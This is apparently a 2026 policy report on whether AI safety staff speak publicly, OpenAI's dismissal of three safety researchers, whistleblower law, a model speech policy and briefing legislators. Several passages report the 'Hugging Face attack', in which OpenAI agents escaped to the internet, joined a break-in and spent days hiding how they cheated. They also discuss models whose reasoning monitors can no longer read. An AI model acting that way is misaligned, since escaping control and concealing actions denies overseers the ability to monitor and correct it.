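Those who wanted staff to speak argued that silence misleads policymakers. Officials are unsure whether the danger is real, and they look to the people who build AI for signs of alarm. If alignment researchers (who try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend) discuss their methods on podcasts without saying they would prefer everyone to stop, listeners will assume they have the problem under control. One advocate reported hearing similar reactions from several elected officials. He thought that even a dozen respected people speaking up inside one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say, and eventually what executives could say.

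An employee of Google DeepMind replied that many safety staff were quiet because they disagreed. This person thought a global ban was politically out of reach and that governments would probably implement one badly. They also thought a public statement would either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues whose cooperation the safety team needed, while a well-argued internal memo might achieve more. Outsiders can't easily check this argument, since they mostly can't see the influence that supposedly justifies the silence.

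The same employee said that large companies let staff speak to journalists if they trust them not to produce headlines like "safety researcher at company A says B". Communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast, the employee said, and hosts usually agree because they want to interview other employees later. Someone who says something inflammatory probably won't be allowed to appear again. The employee thought that being fired was a realistic risk mainly for people who repeatedly ignored explicit instructions, and that companies would care much less about a blunt personal post than an unapproved interview.

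This arrangement troubled the advocate because companies use their safety research as a reason the public should let them continue. He thought a researcher who may discuss that research only if she hides her alarm is helping to reassure people falsely, and that she should consider resigning and explaining why. The DeepMind employee accepted that listeners might draw wrong conclusions from approved interviews, including the employee's own, but considered this a normal drawback of working for a large company.

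An Anthropic employee wrote that a moratorium of several decades would be better than the current course, and that saying such things at work had caused them little social trouble. An OpenAI employee thought the risk of catastrophe in the next few decades was tiny and opposed any pause, but would "happily" support agreeing in advance to ban dangerous superintelligence. Counting employees as "for" or "against" a ban in a headline would have misrepresented both of them.

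The pacing letter weakened one of the arguments for staying quiet. The DeepMind employee had said it would be a shock if even 50 people at the companies publicly asked for everything to shut down. In July 2026, nearly 1,400 signed the letter, which made a milder request. Many were presumably responding to the Hugging Face attack, and signing with hundreds of colleagues also exposes each person less than speaking alone.

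Staff who think they can do more good by persuading colleagues may well be right about their own situation, and nobody should require them to speak publicly. But the DeepMind employee's description of press review gives outsiders good reason not to be reassured when an employee expresses no alarm in an approved interview. A legislative aide who wants a researcher's own view should ask for it in a conversation the company hasn't arranged.

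### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026. All three had been on teams that worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions.

Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni also worked on that investigation, and on commitments between companies to preserve "monitorability", the ability to check what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. Korbak and Balesni had been lead authors on an influential paper about monitorability. Wang was best known outside the company for her work on pacing.

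They had all been open about their worries. Balesni had written publicly that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written, "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and added that he was glad to be allowed to say it. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal story, they had also warned colleagues about possible new model designs that could make AI more capable but harder to understand or control.

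According to the Journal, OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings in September and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models, which are among its most closely guarded secrets. The security staff found that some of the three had set their messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

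On 8 October, they published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to keep its most advanced models monitorable, and to support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety experts. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". They wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal until the week before.

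OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) prints in full. The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It said that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also praised the three researchers' work, agreed that the industry needed to preserve monitorability, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

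The two sides' accounts differ on these points:

| Subject | OpenAI | The researchers | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with METR | The violations went beyond work with an outside evaluation group | Korbak says the company cited the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job | What he sent, and what his authorisation allowed |
| Channels | Korbak says the company cited "unsanctioned channels" | They say they coordinated outside contacts with board members and top executives | Which channels OpenAI had approved, and whether staff knew |
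| Model designs | It suspected a leak to an outside safety researcher | They deny leaking to The Information, a news outlet that reported on the designs, and Balesni denies sharing company secrets | Whether any secret reached anyone outside |
| An executive's email | It has not publicly described Wang's case | Wang says she had old access from recruiting work, asked IT to remove it, opened one message by accident and told the executive | The access records and any later use |
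| Explanation | It keeps individual employment matters private | They say they received nothing in writing | Which policies they broke, and when |

Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes the denials about The Information and the coordination with executives. The details about Wang's recruiting work come from UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, which relays a TechCrunch story. When TechCrunch asked OpenAI which policies the three had broken, the company didn't answer directly. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

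The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI had an interest in protecting its designs, and a researcher who leaked them would have committed a serious breach whatever her reasons. The disappearing messages may have hidden such a leak, but many people use them to keep ordinary conversations private. Nobody can assess OpenAI's claim of a further breach without knowing what the breach was.

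The researchers' evidence also has gaps. Being critics doesn't prove why OpenAI dismissed them, because someone who raises safety concerns can also break an unrelated rule. thezvi notes that most outside commentators believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's record. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, says OpenAI dismissed him on a pretext after he took security concerns to its board. Past disputes are a reason to ask for evidence about the new one, but they don't show why OpenAI dismissed these researchers.

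Both sides could also be partly right. OpenAI may have found real violations and punished them more harshly because it was tired of the people involved. The most useful evidence would include how the company treated similar violations by staff who hadn't criticised it, Korbak's written instructions, and whatever remains of the messages. METR could probably confirm some of the facts, but NPR's story, carried by KJZZ, reports that it declined to comment on the dismissals.

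The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. Instead, OpenAI named METR among its new assessors in November, though on narrower terms than METR had wanted. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 31 October twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and to keep the company's pause on models in place until independent oversight exists.

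The effect on other employees is the same whoever is right. An OpenAI researcher who reads both accounts still can't tell whether the mistake was using Signal, speaking too often to METR, or something that nobody has mentioned. The safest response is to avoid outsiders altogether, which OpenAI says it doesn't want. thezvi argues that statements of support can't fix this, because the company would make them whether or not they were true. It would have to do something it wouldn't do if they were false, such as continuing to employ and promote people who criticise it.

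### What whistleblower law protects

A whistleblower law can override a confidentiality agreement, but only for the people, disclosures and recipients it covers. The table compares California's SB 53, the main US federal bill, and the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) |
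|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and people who help them report | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for AI developers | Breaches of the AI Act and of some other EU laws | Security weaknesses, violations of federal AI-related law, and failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
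| To whom | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | The employer or a public authority; the public in limited cases | People inside the company or the federal government |
| Main gaps | Most other staff, contractors, lesser dangers, and reports to journalists or evaluators | Dangers that break no rule | It isn't law |

SB 53 also forbids contracts that would prevent a protected report. A large developer must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

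Sayidali and colleagues object to SB 53's high threshold for a catastrophic risk (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). They ask what would have happened if an OpenAI employee had foreseen the escape that led to the Hugging Face attack and warned the government. Since that attack injured nobody, she might have struggled to show that she feared a catastrophe that large. She would have been better protected if she could point to a violation of SB 53, such as a false public statement about catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law protects a wider range of employees, but mainly when they report a violation of law.

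The law might therefore protect Korbak's internal warnings more than his conversations with METR. Telling a manager could count as a protected report if he reasonably believed that losing the ability to monitor models created a catastrophic danger. He would also have to show that the warnings contributed to his dismissal. SB 53 doesn't list METR as a recipient, so it doesn't clearly protect his conversations with METR.

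The EU's Directive covers more people and generally makes the employer prove that a punishment had nothing to do with the report. A worker may report to the authorities without first telling the company. She may go public if the authorities don't act within the legal time limit, normally three months, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. But a worker can't rely on the Directive if her concern is about something the AI Act allows. A researcher employed in San Francisco could send a report to the EU's AI Office, but would probably find it hard to challenge a dismissal in California under European law.

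US federal law has no general protection for private-sector employees who warn about dangers that are still legal. Senator Chuck Grassley's bill would protect such employees at AI companies. It uses the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the law that covers federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read this phrase as requiring a catastrophe. The bill would also stop companies from using agreements signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration.

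The bill dates from May 2025 and was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In late September, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill would give employees up to six years to file a claim but no financial reward for reporting.

A second route is the annual defence bill. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed adding nearly identical protections to it. A vote to begin debate on the Senate's version failed in July, and debate had still not begun by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In early December, congressional leaders were preparing to release a final text negotiated between the two chambers, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves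 closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. An employee shouldn't rely on the protections unless they appear in that text and the president signs it.

Congress could also weaken the state law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most advanced models, would replace state safety laws such as California's with federal rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to override only less strict state laws. Democrats will control both chambers from January, when unfinished bills expire and sponsors have to reintroduce them. Safety staff in California should check whether any new version keeps SB 53's whistleblower protections or includes equivalent ones.

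### A model speech policy

None of these laws helps a researcher work out whether she may send a particular graph to METR, so the company has to answer that itself. The policy below first sorts information into three categories. Its job titles and deadlines are suggestions.

| Category | Examples | Who approves sharing it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Personal opinions, published results, general technical knowledge | Nobody | None |
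| Project | Unpublished test methods and results, accounts of incidents without secrets | The head of safety research or a named deputy, once for each project | 5 working days, after which the employee may go ahead |
| Restricted | Model designs and weights, unfixed security flaws, customer data, private messages | The chief scientist and the head of security, case by case | 10 working days, after which the request goes to appeal |

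The rules for using the categories are:

1. **Opinions.** Staff may publish their views on AI risk, the company and public policy without approval. They must make clear that they speak for themselves, and reveal only open information. The company decides who speaks on its behalf.
2. **Written authorisation.** An authorisation for a technical exchange names the employee, the outside organisation, the subjects, the categories of information and the channels. It has an end date, and both the employee and the outside organisation keep a copy.
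3. **Named contacts.** Each team has one contact in safety research and one in the legal department. An employee who describes her plan to them accurately and follows their written answer has not broken the policy, even if the answer was wrong.
4. **Review.** Reviewers may remove only information that the authorisation doesn't cover. They mark each cut and give a reason. Communications staff may suggest changes to a personal text but can't insist on them.
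5. **Appeal.** An employee may appeal to a panel made up of a member of the board's safety committee, a senior researcher from another team, and an outsider bound by confidentiality whom both sides accept. The panel decides within ten working days, or two if the matter is urgent.
6. **Protected reports.** Staff may take any category of information to a public authority where the law allows it, or to a lawyer for advice about doing so. They don't need permission and don't have to tell the company.
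7. **Mistakes.** The company will not dismiss an employee for a first mistake made in good faith if she reports it within two working days.
8. **Discipline.** The company may suspend an employee's access at once. Before it dismisses her over outside contact, it tells her in writing which rule she broke, with what information, to whom and when. The panel then reviews the evidence and how the company treated similar cases.
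9. **Publication.** If the employee agrees, the company publishes the panel's decision with any secrets removed.
10. **Shares and new rules.** The company never makes vested shares depend on silence. A change to this policy applies only to what staff do afterwards.

A company's lawyers will probably object most to the five-day limit, because a slow reviewer could let sensitive information out. But the limit covers only project information going to an organisation the company has already approved. Without it, a reviewer can block an exchange by ignoring the request. Restricted information needs explicit approval, because nobody can take back a model's design once it has left the company.

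Employers in California can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, so a policy that exists only on the company's internal website may offer little protection. The rules on appeal, discipline and shares should be in the employment contract.

### Trying the policy on the OpenAI case

Under this policy, Korbak would have had an authorisation that named METR and listed what he could discuss and how. If it excluded Signal, using Signal for project information would have been a violation, and he would have known that beforehand. If it didn't restrict channels, OpenAI couldn't have cited "unsanctioned channels" as a reason. A company-approved channel that keeps records would also have reduced the need to inspect anyone's personal phone.

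The panel would have ruled on the suspected leak of model designs. If OpenAI had shown that one of the three sent restricted information to an outsider without approval, the policy would have allowed it to dismiss that person, even if they sincerely wanted to reduce the risk. If OpenAI had shown only that some messages had disappeared, the panel should have found the leak unproven. The panel would also have had to judge each researcher separately, since evidence against one isn't evidence against the others.

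Wang's case, as she describes it, has little to do with speech. Her request to IT and her message to the executive should both have left records. The rule on mistakes would have protected her job if those records support her account, but not if they show that she kept reading the executive's email. OpenAI says that all three violated its policies more than once, and the panel would have asked for the date of each violation.

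The policy would also have changed what the public knows. OpenAI says it has stayed silent because it keeps employment matters private. That is a good reason when an employee wants privacy, but a weaker one when the employee is asking for an explanation. With the researchers' agreement, OpenAI could have published which rules it believed they had broken and whether the panel agreed, without describing the designs.

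The researchers' warning about the designs is the hardest problem. If a new architecture makes a model's reasoning harder to read, outside evaluators need to know, but the architecture is restricted information. Even an opinion can reveal it. "I worry that models will stop writing down their reasoning" is a general view, but "I'm worried about the model we are training now" gives competitors information about that model. The policy would let the researchers make the first statement freely. For the second, they would have to ask the chief scientist to approve a confidential briefing for METR, and appeal if he refused.

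The board's safety committee has only one seat on the panel, but its member would at least hear the argument. If the panel also refused, the researchers could then only report to a public authority, and they would need a lawyer to tell them whether the law protected the report.

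## Briefing legislators and taking part in public consultation

A safety researcher rarely needs to consult a lawyer before briefing a legislator, because most briefings draw on published results and general knowledge, which her employer has little reason to keep private. It is harder to make an hour useful to someone who may have to vote on AI but has no time to read about it.

### A briefing from start to finish

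The researcher should first find out what the legislator has to decide, and when. In October 2026, for example, the New York City Council was considering whether to require third-party approval for AI systems in the city (Associated Press, *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council*, 2026). A council member considering that bill needs to know what an outside test of a finished system can and can't detect. An hour on how companies train their models would be less useful to her, because a city has little control over training.

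The legislative calendar also affects what is useful in a briefing. In mid-September, the House of Representatives had one week of business left before a break that would last until after the midterm elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An aide briefed that week would probably have found three good questions for a later hearing more useful than a proposed amendment.

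The next choice is who speaks. The person who ran a test can best explain what it found, while a policy specialist knows more about what a clause in a bill would require. One or two speakers are usually enough. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* describes plans for three prominent voices on AI risk, Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, to address senators for an hour on 16 September. Split evenly, that hour gives each speaker twenty minutes, including time for senators' questions.

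At the start of the meeting, the researcher should disclose her interests. It takes half a minute:

> I work on the safety of Company A's models, and part of my pay is in shares. Your office asked for this meeting, and our policy team knows I'm here. A colleague checked my slides for secrets and changed nothing else. I'll give the company's published position on our tests and my own opinion of the bill.

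The last two sentences matter because listeners easily confuse an employee's views with the company's. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at the company, wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He then gave his personal estimate, more than 10% within the next decade, according to The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. The estimate was clearly his own, but "we" could have meant Anthropic, its safety staff or everyone who agrees with him. An aide who hears a statement like this in a meeting can ask whom "we" refers to.

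A researcher briefing legislators should present her evidence together with the best objection to it, because an aide who first hears the objection from a lobbyist will wonder what else she left out. For example, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that Claude made the code for training a small model 3 times faster in a test in May 2025, and 52 times faster in April 2026. A researcher who cites the 52-fold speedup should also mention the objection that the task, unlike most research, was narrow and had a clear score.

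Afterwards, she sends written answers to any questions she couldn't answer in the room, ideally within a week. Each answer should give a source or say there isn't one, and should state whether the company has approved it. She should also correct anything she got wrong. An aide may copy one of her sentences into a memo months later, when she isn't there to explain it.

### When a briefing becomes lobbying

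A lobbyist tries to get a particular decision, while a researcher giving a briefing tries to help legislators understand the evidence, including evidence for a decision her employer would dislike. Someone employed as a safety researcher may do either. If a company sends its best-known safety researcher to explain why an audit deadline is impractical, she is lobbying, even if her presentation is highly technical.

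The US federal Lobbying Disclosure Act treats most communications with Congress about legislation on an employer's behalf as lobbying contacts, but exempts committee testimony and written answers to an official's request for specific information. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if she makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20% of her working time over three months on lobbying. Most safety researchers could therefore lobby several times a year without appearing on the register, so an aide has to ask who arranged a meeting and what the company wants from it.

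If a company policy officer joins the researcher at a briefing, the aide can learn what the company would accept and may get a commitment, which a researcher usually can't give. But the researcher will probably be more careful about criticising a position her colleague has to defend, and the aide should treat what she says as the company's message.

What legislators learn from a company can depend on which employees they speak with. After OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said he had spoken with OpenAI employees, Henrys reports in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*. Engineers could have told him what the agents did, while policy staff could mostly have told him what OpenAI wanted to say about it.

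One solution is to split the meeting. The researcher and the policy officer explain the company's position together, then the officer leaves and the researcher takes technical questions. If the company won't agree to that, the aide can still ask the researcher which of her conclusions her colleagues dispute, and ask the officer whether the company will repeat its main claims in writing.

### What ControlAI did, and what its figures can't show

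The campaign group ControlAI has published an unusually detailed account of its briefings, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. In it, Leticia García Martínez describes meeting more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, a similar share in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She held eight more meetings with only the parliamentarians' staff.

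Two people from ControlAI usually gave each briefing, which lasted 45 minutes. Many lawmakers agreed to meet after an unsolicited message and several reminders. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot now and then. Their offices had few staff and almost nobody with time to research the subject.

She thought she lacked the authority to convince lawmakers herself that AI could cause human extinction, so she began by showing them a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. She let them read the names of the scientists and company executives who had signed it, then explained what worried the signatories. She avoided jargon, and compared AI with bridges and new medicines, which have to meet safety standards before anyone uses them. She also left newspaper articles for them to read.

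At the end she asked for public support for ControlAI's campaign. One in three lawmakers gave it, acknowledging the concern that AI poses an extinction risk and calling for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. They signed even though ControlAI had heard at the outset that no lawmaker would sign such strong wording.

The results don't show that the briefings caused the support. Lawmakers who accept a meeting about the dangers of AI may already be worried about them. Some may have signed because a colleague had, or because of the news that month. The figure also comes from the group whose work it measures, and García Martínez published it partly to encourage others to do the same.

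A campaign could better estimate how much its briefings increase support by delaying some of them. Suppose 80 lawmakers agree to a meeting. The campaign chooses 40 at random to brief in spring and briefs the other 40 in autumn. In early summer it sends all 80 the same written request for support. If 13 of the first group and 4 of the second sign, the briefings probably account for about 9 of the 13 signatures. A month later, someone outside the campaign could ask the lawmakers to explain the concern and the best objection to it, since a signature doesn't show that they understood either.

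Starting with famous names also has a drawback, because the list shows that many experts are worried but not how likely the danger is or how many other experts disagree. A safety researcher needs such a list less because she can describe tests she ran herself.

A researcher could also adopt ControlAI's habit of asking what belief lies behind an objection. One parliamentarian said that if a company was building something too dangerous, its board would stop it. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always work that way. The researcher could then describe what her own company's board does and doesn't see.

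An American advocate who had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023 was more cautious, usually mentioning loss of control in a longer list of threats without dwelling on it. The advocate later decided that sudden jumps in capability and the automation of AI research deserved more emphasis, and that staff had become more willing to hear about them. Many staffers had asked for draft legislation. The advocate regretted not bringing a one-page summary to the early meetings.

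The advocate thought the main effect had been to move AI up each office's list of priorities. Someone with longer experience of AI policy in Washington doubted even that, warning that staffers are good at seeming to listen and that many other groups want their own issues moved up too. García Martínez also warns against reading much into politeness, and judges a meeting by whether the lawmaker then does something, such as introducing her to a colleague.

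Both advocates came to think that a visitor should bring a concrete proposal. A safety researcher may not be free to bring one, because bill text from an employee looks like the company's position. She can still say what a rule must achieve, such as informing officials of an escaped model within a day, and leave the wording to the aide.

### What witnesses could say at three hearings

What a witness can add depends largely on where they work, as hearings in September 2024, September 2026 and October 2026 showed.

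| Witnesses | What they could disclose | Main limit | What legislators wanted from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former insiders, Senate, 2024 | How companies made decisions while they were there | Their knowledge was ageing | Help with a draft law on licensing and liability |
| Evaluators, Senate, 2026 | Their own research and findings about the Hugging Face attack | They had seen only what companies showed them | Whether people can still follow models' reasoning, and whether safeguards would help China |
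| Company staff, New York, 2026 | Their employer's safeguards and positions | They spoke for the company, mostly from its policy team | A figure for the worst-case risk, and who is liable |
| Former insiders, Senate and New York, 2026 | Their experience, and opinions that an employer might have discouraged | They no longer had access to internal evidence | How to regulate AI without losing a race with China |

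#### The Senate in 2024

The hearing on 17 September 2024 was part of a series on AI held by a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) found that participants in the series overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. At this hearing, the senators heard from former insiders instead. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) records Senator Josh Hawley saying that the executives who had testified earlier always seemed to have a large financial interest in what they were saying. He thought the former insiders could begin to test the executives' promises.

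Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, says in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) that she chose to talk about subjects on which the conversation inside AI companies differed most from the one outside. Outsiders can't easily learn about these differences from published documents.

*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) draws on Saunders's three years on OpenAI's technical staff. He said that for long periods, security weaknesses would have allowed him or hundreds of other engineers to steal the company's most advanced models. TechTarget reports that he asked for tests before and after release, a duty to share the results, and protection for whistleblowers. The security claim was the most useful part because senators could ask OpenAI whether it was true and whether the company had fixed the problem.

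#### Evaluators before the Senate

On 30 September 2026, Hawley chaired another subcommittee's hearing about AI agents that act outside human control. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation. The senators therefore learned about his company from outsiders.

Chris Painter, METR's president, gave the fullest account of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined the message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents then spent days trying to hide how they had cheated. Painter could give these details because METR had already published its findings. He also asked companies and the government to tell the public more about what models can do, how well safeguards work and what goes wrong (Krishnan,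 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was blunter about how little METR had seen. He said there had been several groups of rogue agents and that OpenAI let METR investigate only one (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He doesn't depend on OpenAI for access, so he risks less by criticizing it. But he left in 2024 and had to quote a public statement by Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, for a view from inside the company. Senators should give more weight to Painter on what the agents did, and could reasonably ask Painter whether Kokotajlo was right about the limits on METR's investigation.

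Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far away AI systems were from communicating in a form that people couldn't clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," said Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research. He explained that a year earlier, researchers had studied an OpenAI model whose reasoning was partly not in English and not fully understandable.

The short answer could lead a senator to believe that nobody can now read any model's reasoning. Kokotajlo told the same hearing that reading models' reasoning had given people a decent understanding of them for several years, but that this seemed to be ending. A written follow-up could have settled how much of that model's reasoning was unclear, and whether the unclear parts would have hidden anything important.

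Hobbhahn recommended outside evaluation throughout a model's development, stronger monitoring, and preserving people's ability to inspect the model's reasoning. His organisation, Apollo, does outside evaluations and offers a monitoring tool called Watcher. His advice may well be right, but a legislator should know that Apollo could benefit from it.

The senators were more interested in liability and China. Hawley wanted companies to pay for damage their systems cause. Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that American restraint would help China, while Gallego doubted that the Chinese government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

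#### Company staff in New York

The New York City Council questioned current employees of four AI companies under oath on 5 October. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy staff. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026).

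Menin asked each of them to quantify the worst-case risk from AI. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she didn't know whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, and didn't think it mattered, because none of those was acceptable. She added that OpenAI should not train models without an extremely strong case that people could keep them under control. Menin called the response "flippant at best".

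Dwyer was right not to invent a number, since people with very different estimates may want the same policy. But she didn't explain who decides whether a case is strong enough. Menin could have asked OpenAI to send, within two weeks, the case for its most capable current model, the name of the person who accepted it, and an example of a model the company had held back because its case was too weak.

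Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that council members asked Dwyer about the safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed. She replied that she hadn't been involved and didn't know whether OpenAI had dismissed them for sharing information, and she pointed to the company's policies against retaliation. A witness may truthfully not know something that others at her company know well. Legislators can reduce this problem by sending their main questions in advance and asking the company to bring someone who can answer them.

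Coxon also testified, a few weeks after leaving Anthropic. He said the companies followed a startup's instinct to "move fast, break things, fix them later", and that he thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. Because his knowledge of Anthropic was recent, his description of the companies is useful evidence, but his view about losing control is still only a forecast.

### Consultations and the EU's Code of Practice

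A public consultation reaches people who would never be invited to a hearing. It also lets the organiser decide who comments in writing and who takes part in discussions, and this division caused most of the complaints about the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

The AI Act gave participants unequal roles. The AI Office could invite model providers and national authorities to help draw up the Code, while civil society groups, academics and others could "support the process". Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening session in September 2024. Independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, ran four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance. They published three drafts, took written comments on each, and finished in July 2025, about two months late.

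All registered participants could comment on the drafts and attend the general sessions. Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that these workshops gave the largest companies privileged access. They said civil society groups could often do little in meetings except vote for one another's questions in an app. Other groups objected that the third draft had made it optional to assess some risks to fundamental rights.

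The Commission justified the workshops by saying that providers were the Code's main addressees, and it promised to share minutes with the other participants. The providers' role is a good reason to ask their engineers whether a proposed test is feasible, but a weaker reason to discuss in a separate meeting which risks companies must assess, because the people exposed to those risks have at least as much at stake. Minutes help, but people who read them afterward can't correct a company's claim during the meeting.

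The final Code requires signatories to assess four specific risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. When signatories look for other risks, they must consider risks to fundamental rights, among others. This doesn't prove the workshops changed the outcome, since people who worry mainly about catastrophes might have chosen a similar list without lobbying. To show whose arguments had an effect, someone would need to compare the successive drafts with dated comments from each side.

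Civil society groups without access to the meetings can still write a useful response if they address the exact question the agency has to decide. In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that month that the agency "does not have the authority to preempt state law" (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). Anyone who later challenges the statement in court can point out that the agency had heard the objection.

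Safety staff can contribute facts that neither lawyers nor campaigners have, such as how long a test takes or what it misses. Their company's response to a consultation usually goes through its policy team, which may cut such details if they weaken the company's argument. Safety staff could ask to attach a technical annex under their own names. The company would still have to approve it for release, but readers could see which parts came from the people who run the tests.

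### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the main American bill on which safety staff might have been expected to advise. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. According to Saxena, they had already published a 269-page discussion draft on AI policy on 4 June, which they later divided into separate bills. Legislators can respond to an incident that quickly only if somebody has already done the drafting, so a researcher's advice may be most useful when AI is out of the news.

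As introduced, the bill covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and undergo independent audits. A new under secretary of commerce would license the auditors. The commerce secretary could restrict or suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

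Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of licensed auditing, praised the sponsors for inviting criticism of the draft and acting on it. But it wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. The Hugging Face case supports that request, because OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet in May, and that would not have counted as an imminent catastrophe.

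The sponsors now disagree about state law. The July version would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues add that her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. He had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December. She had not published her full text by the end of November, so the bill will probably lapse with this Congress.

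OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company had not previously backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wants a single national standard, which a law that lets stricter state rules survive would only partly provide. The association was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the original version of the bill.

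The timing of a company's support also matters. On 9 September, California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. The Business Times reports that OpenAI announced its support around the time the governor's office said he had signed the bill. This was too late to affect whether it passed. Support for the federal audit requirement could have more effect because it came while Congress could still change the requirement.

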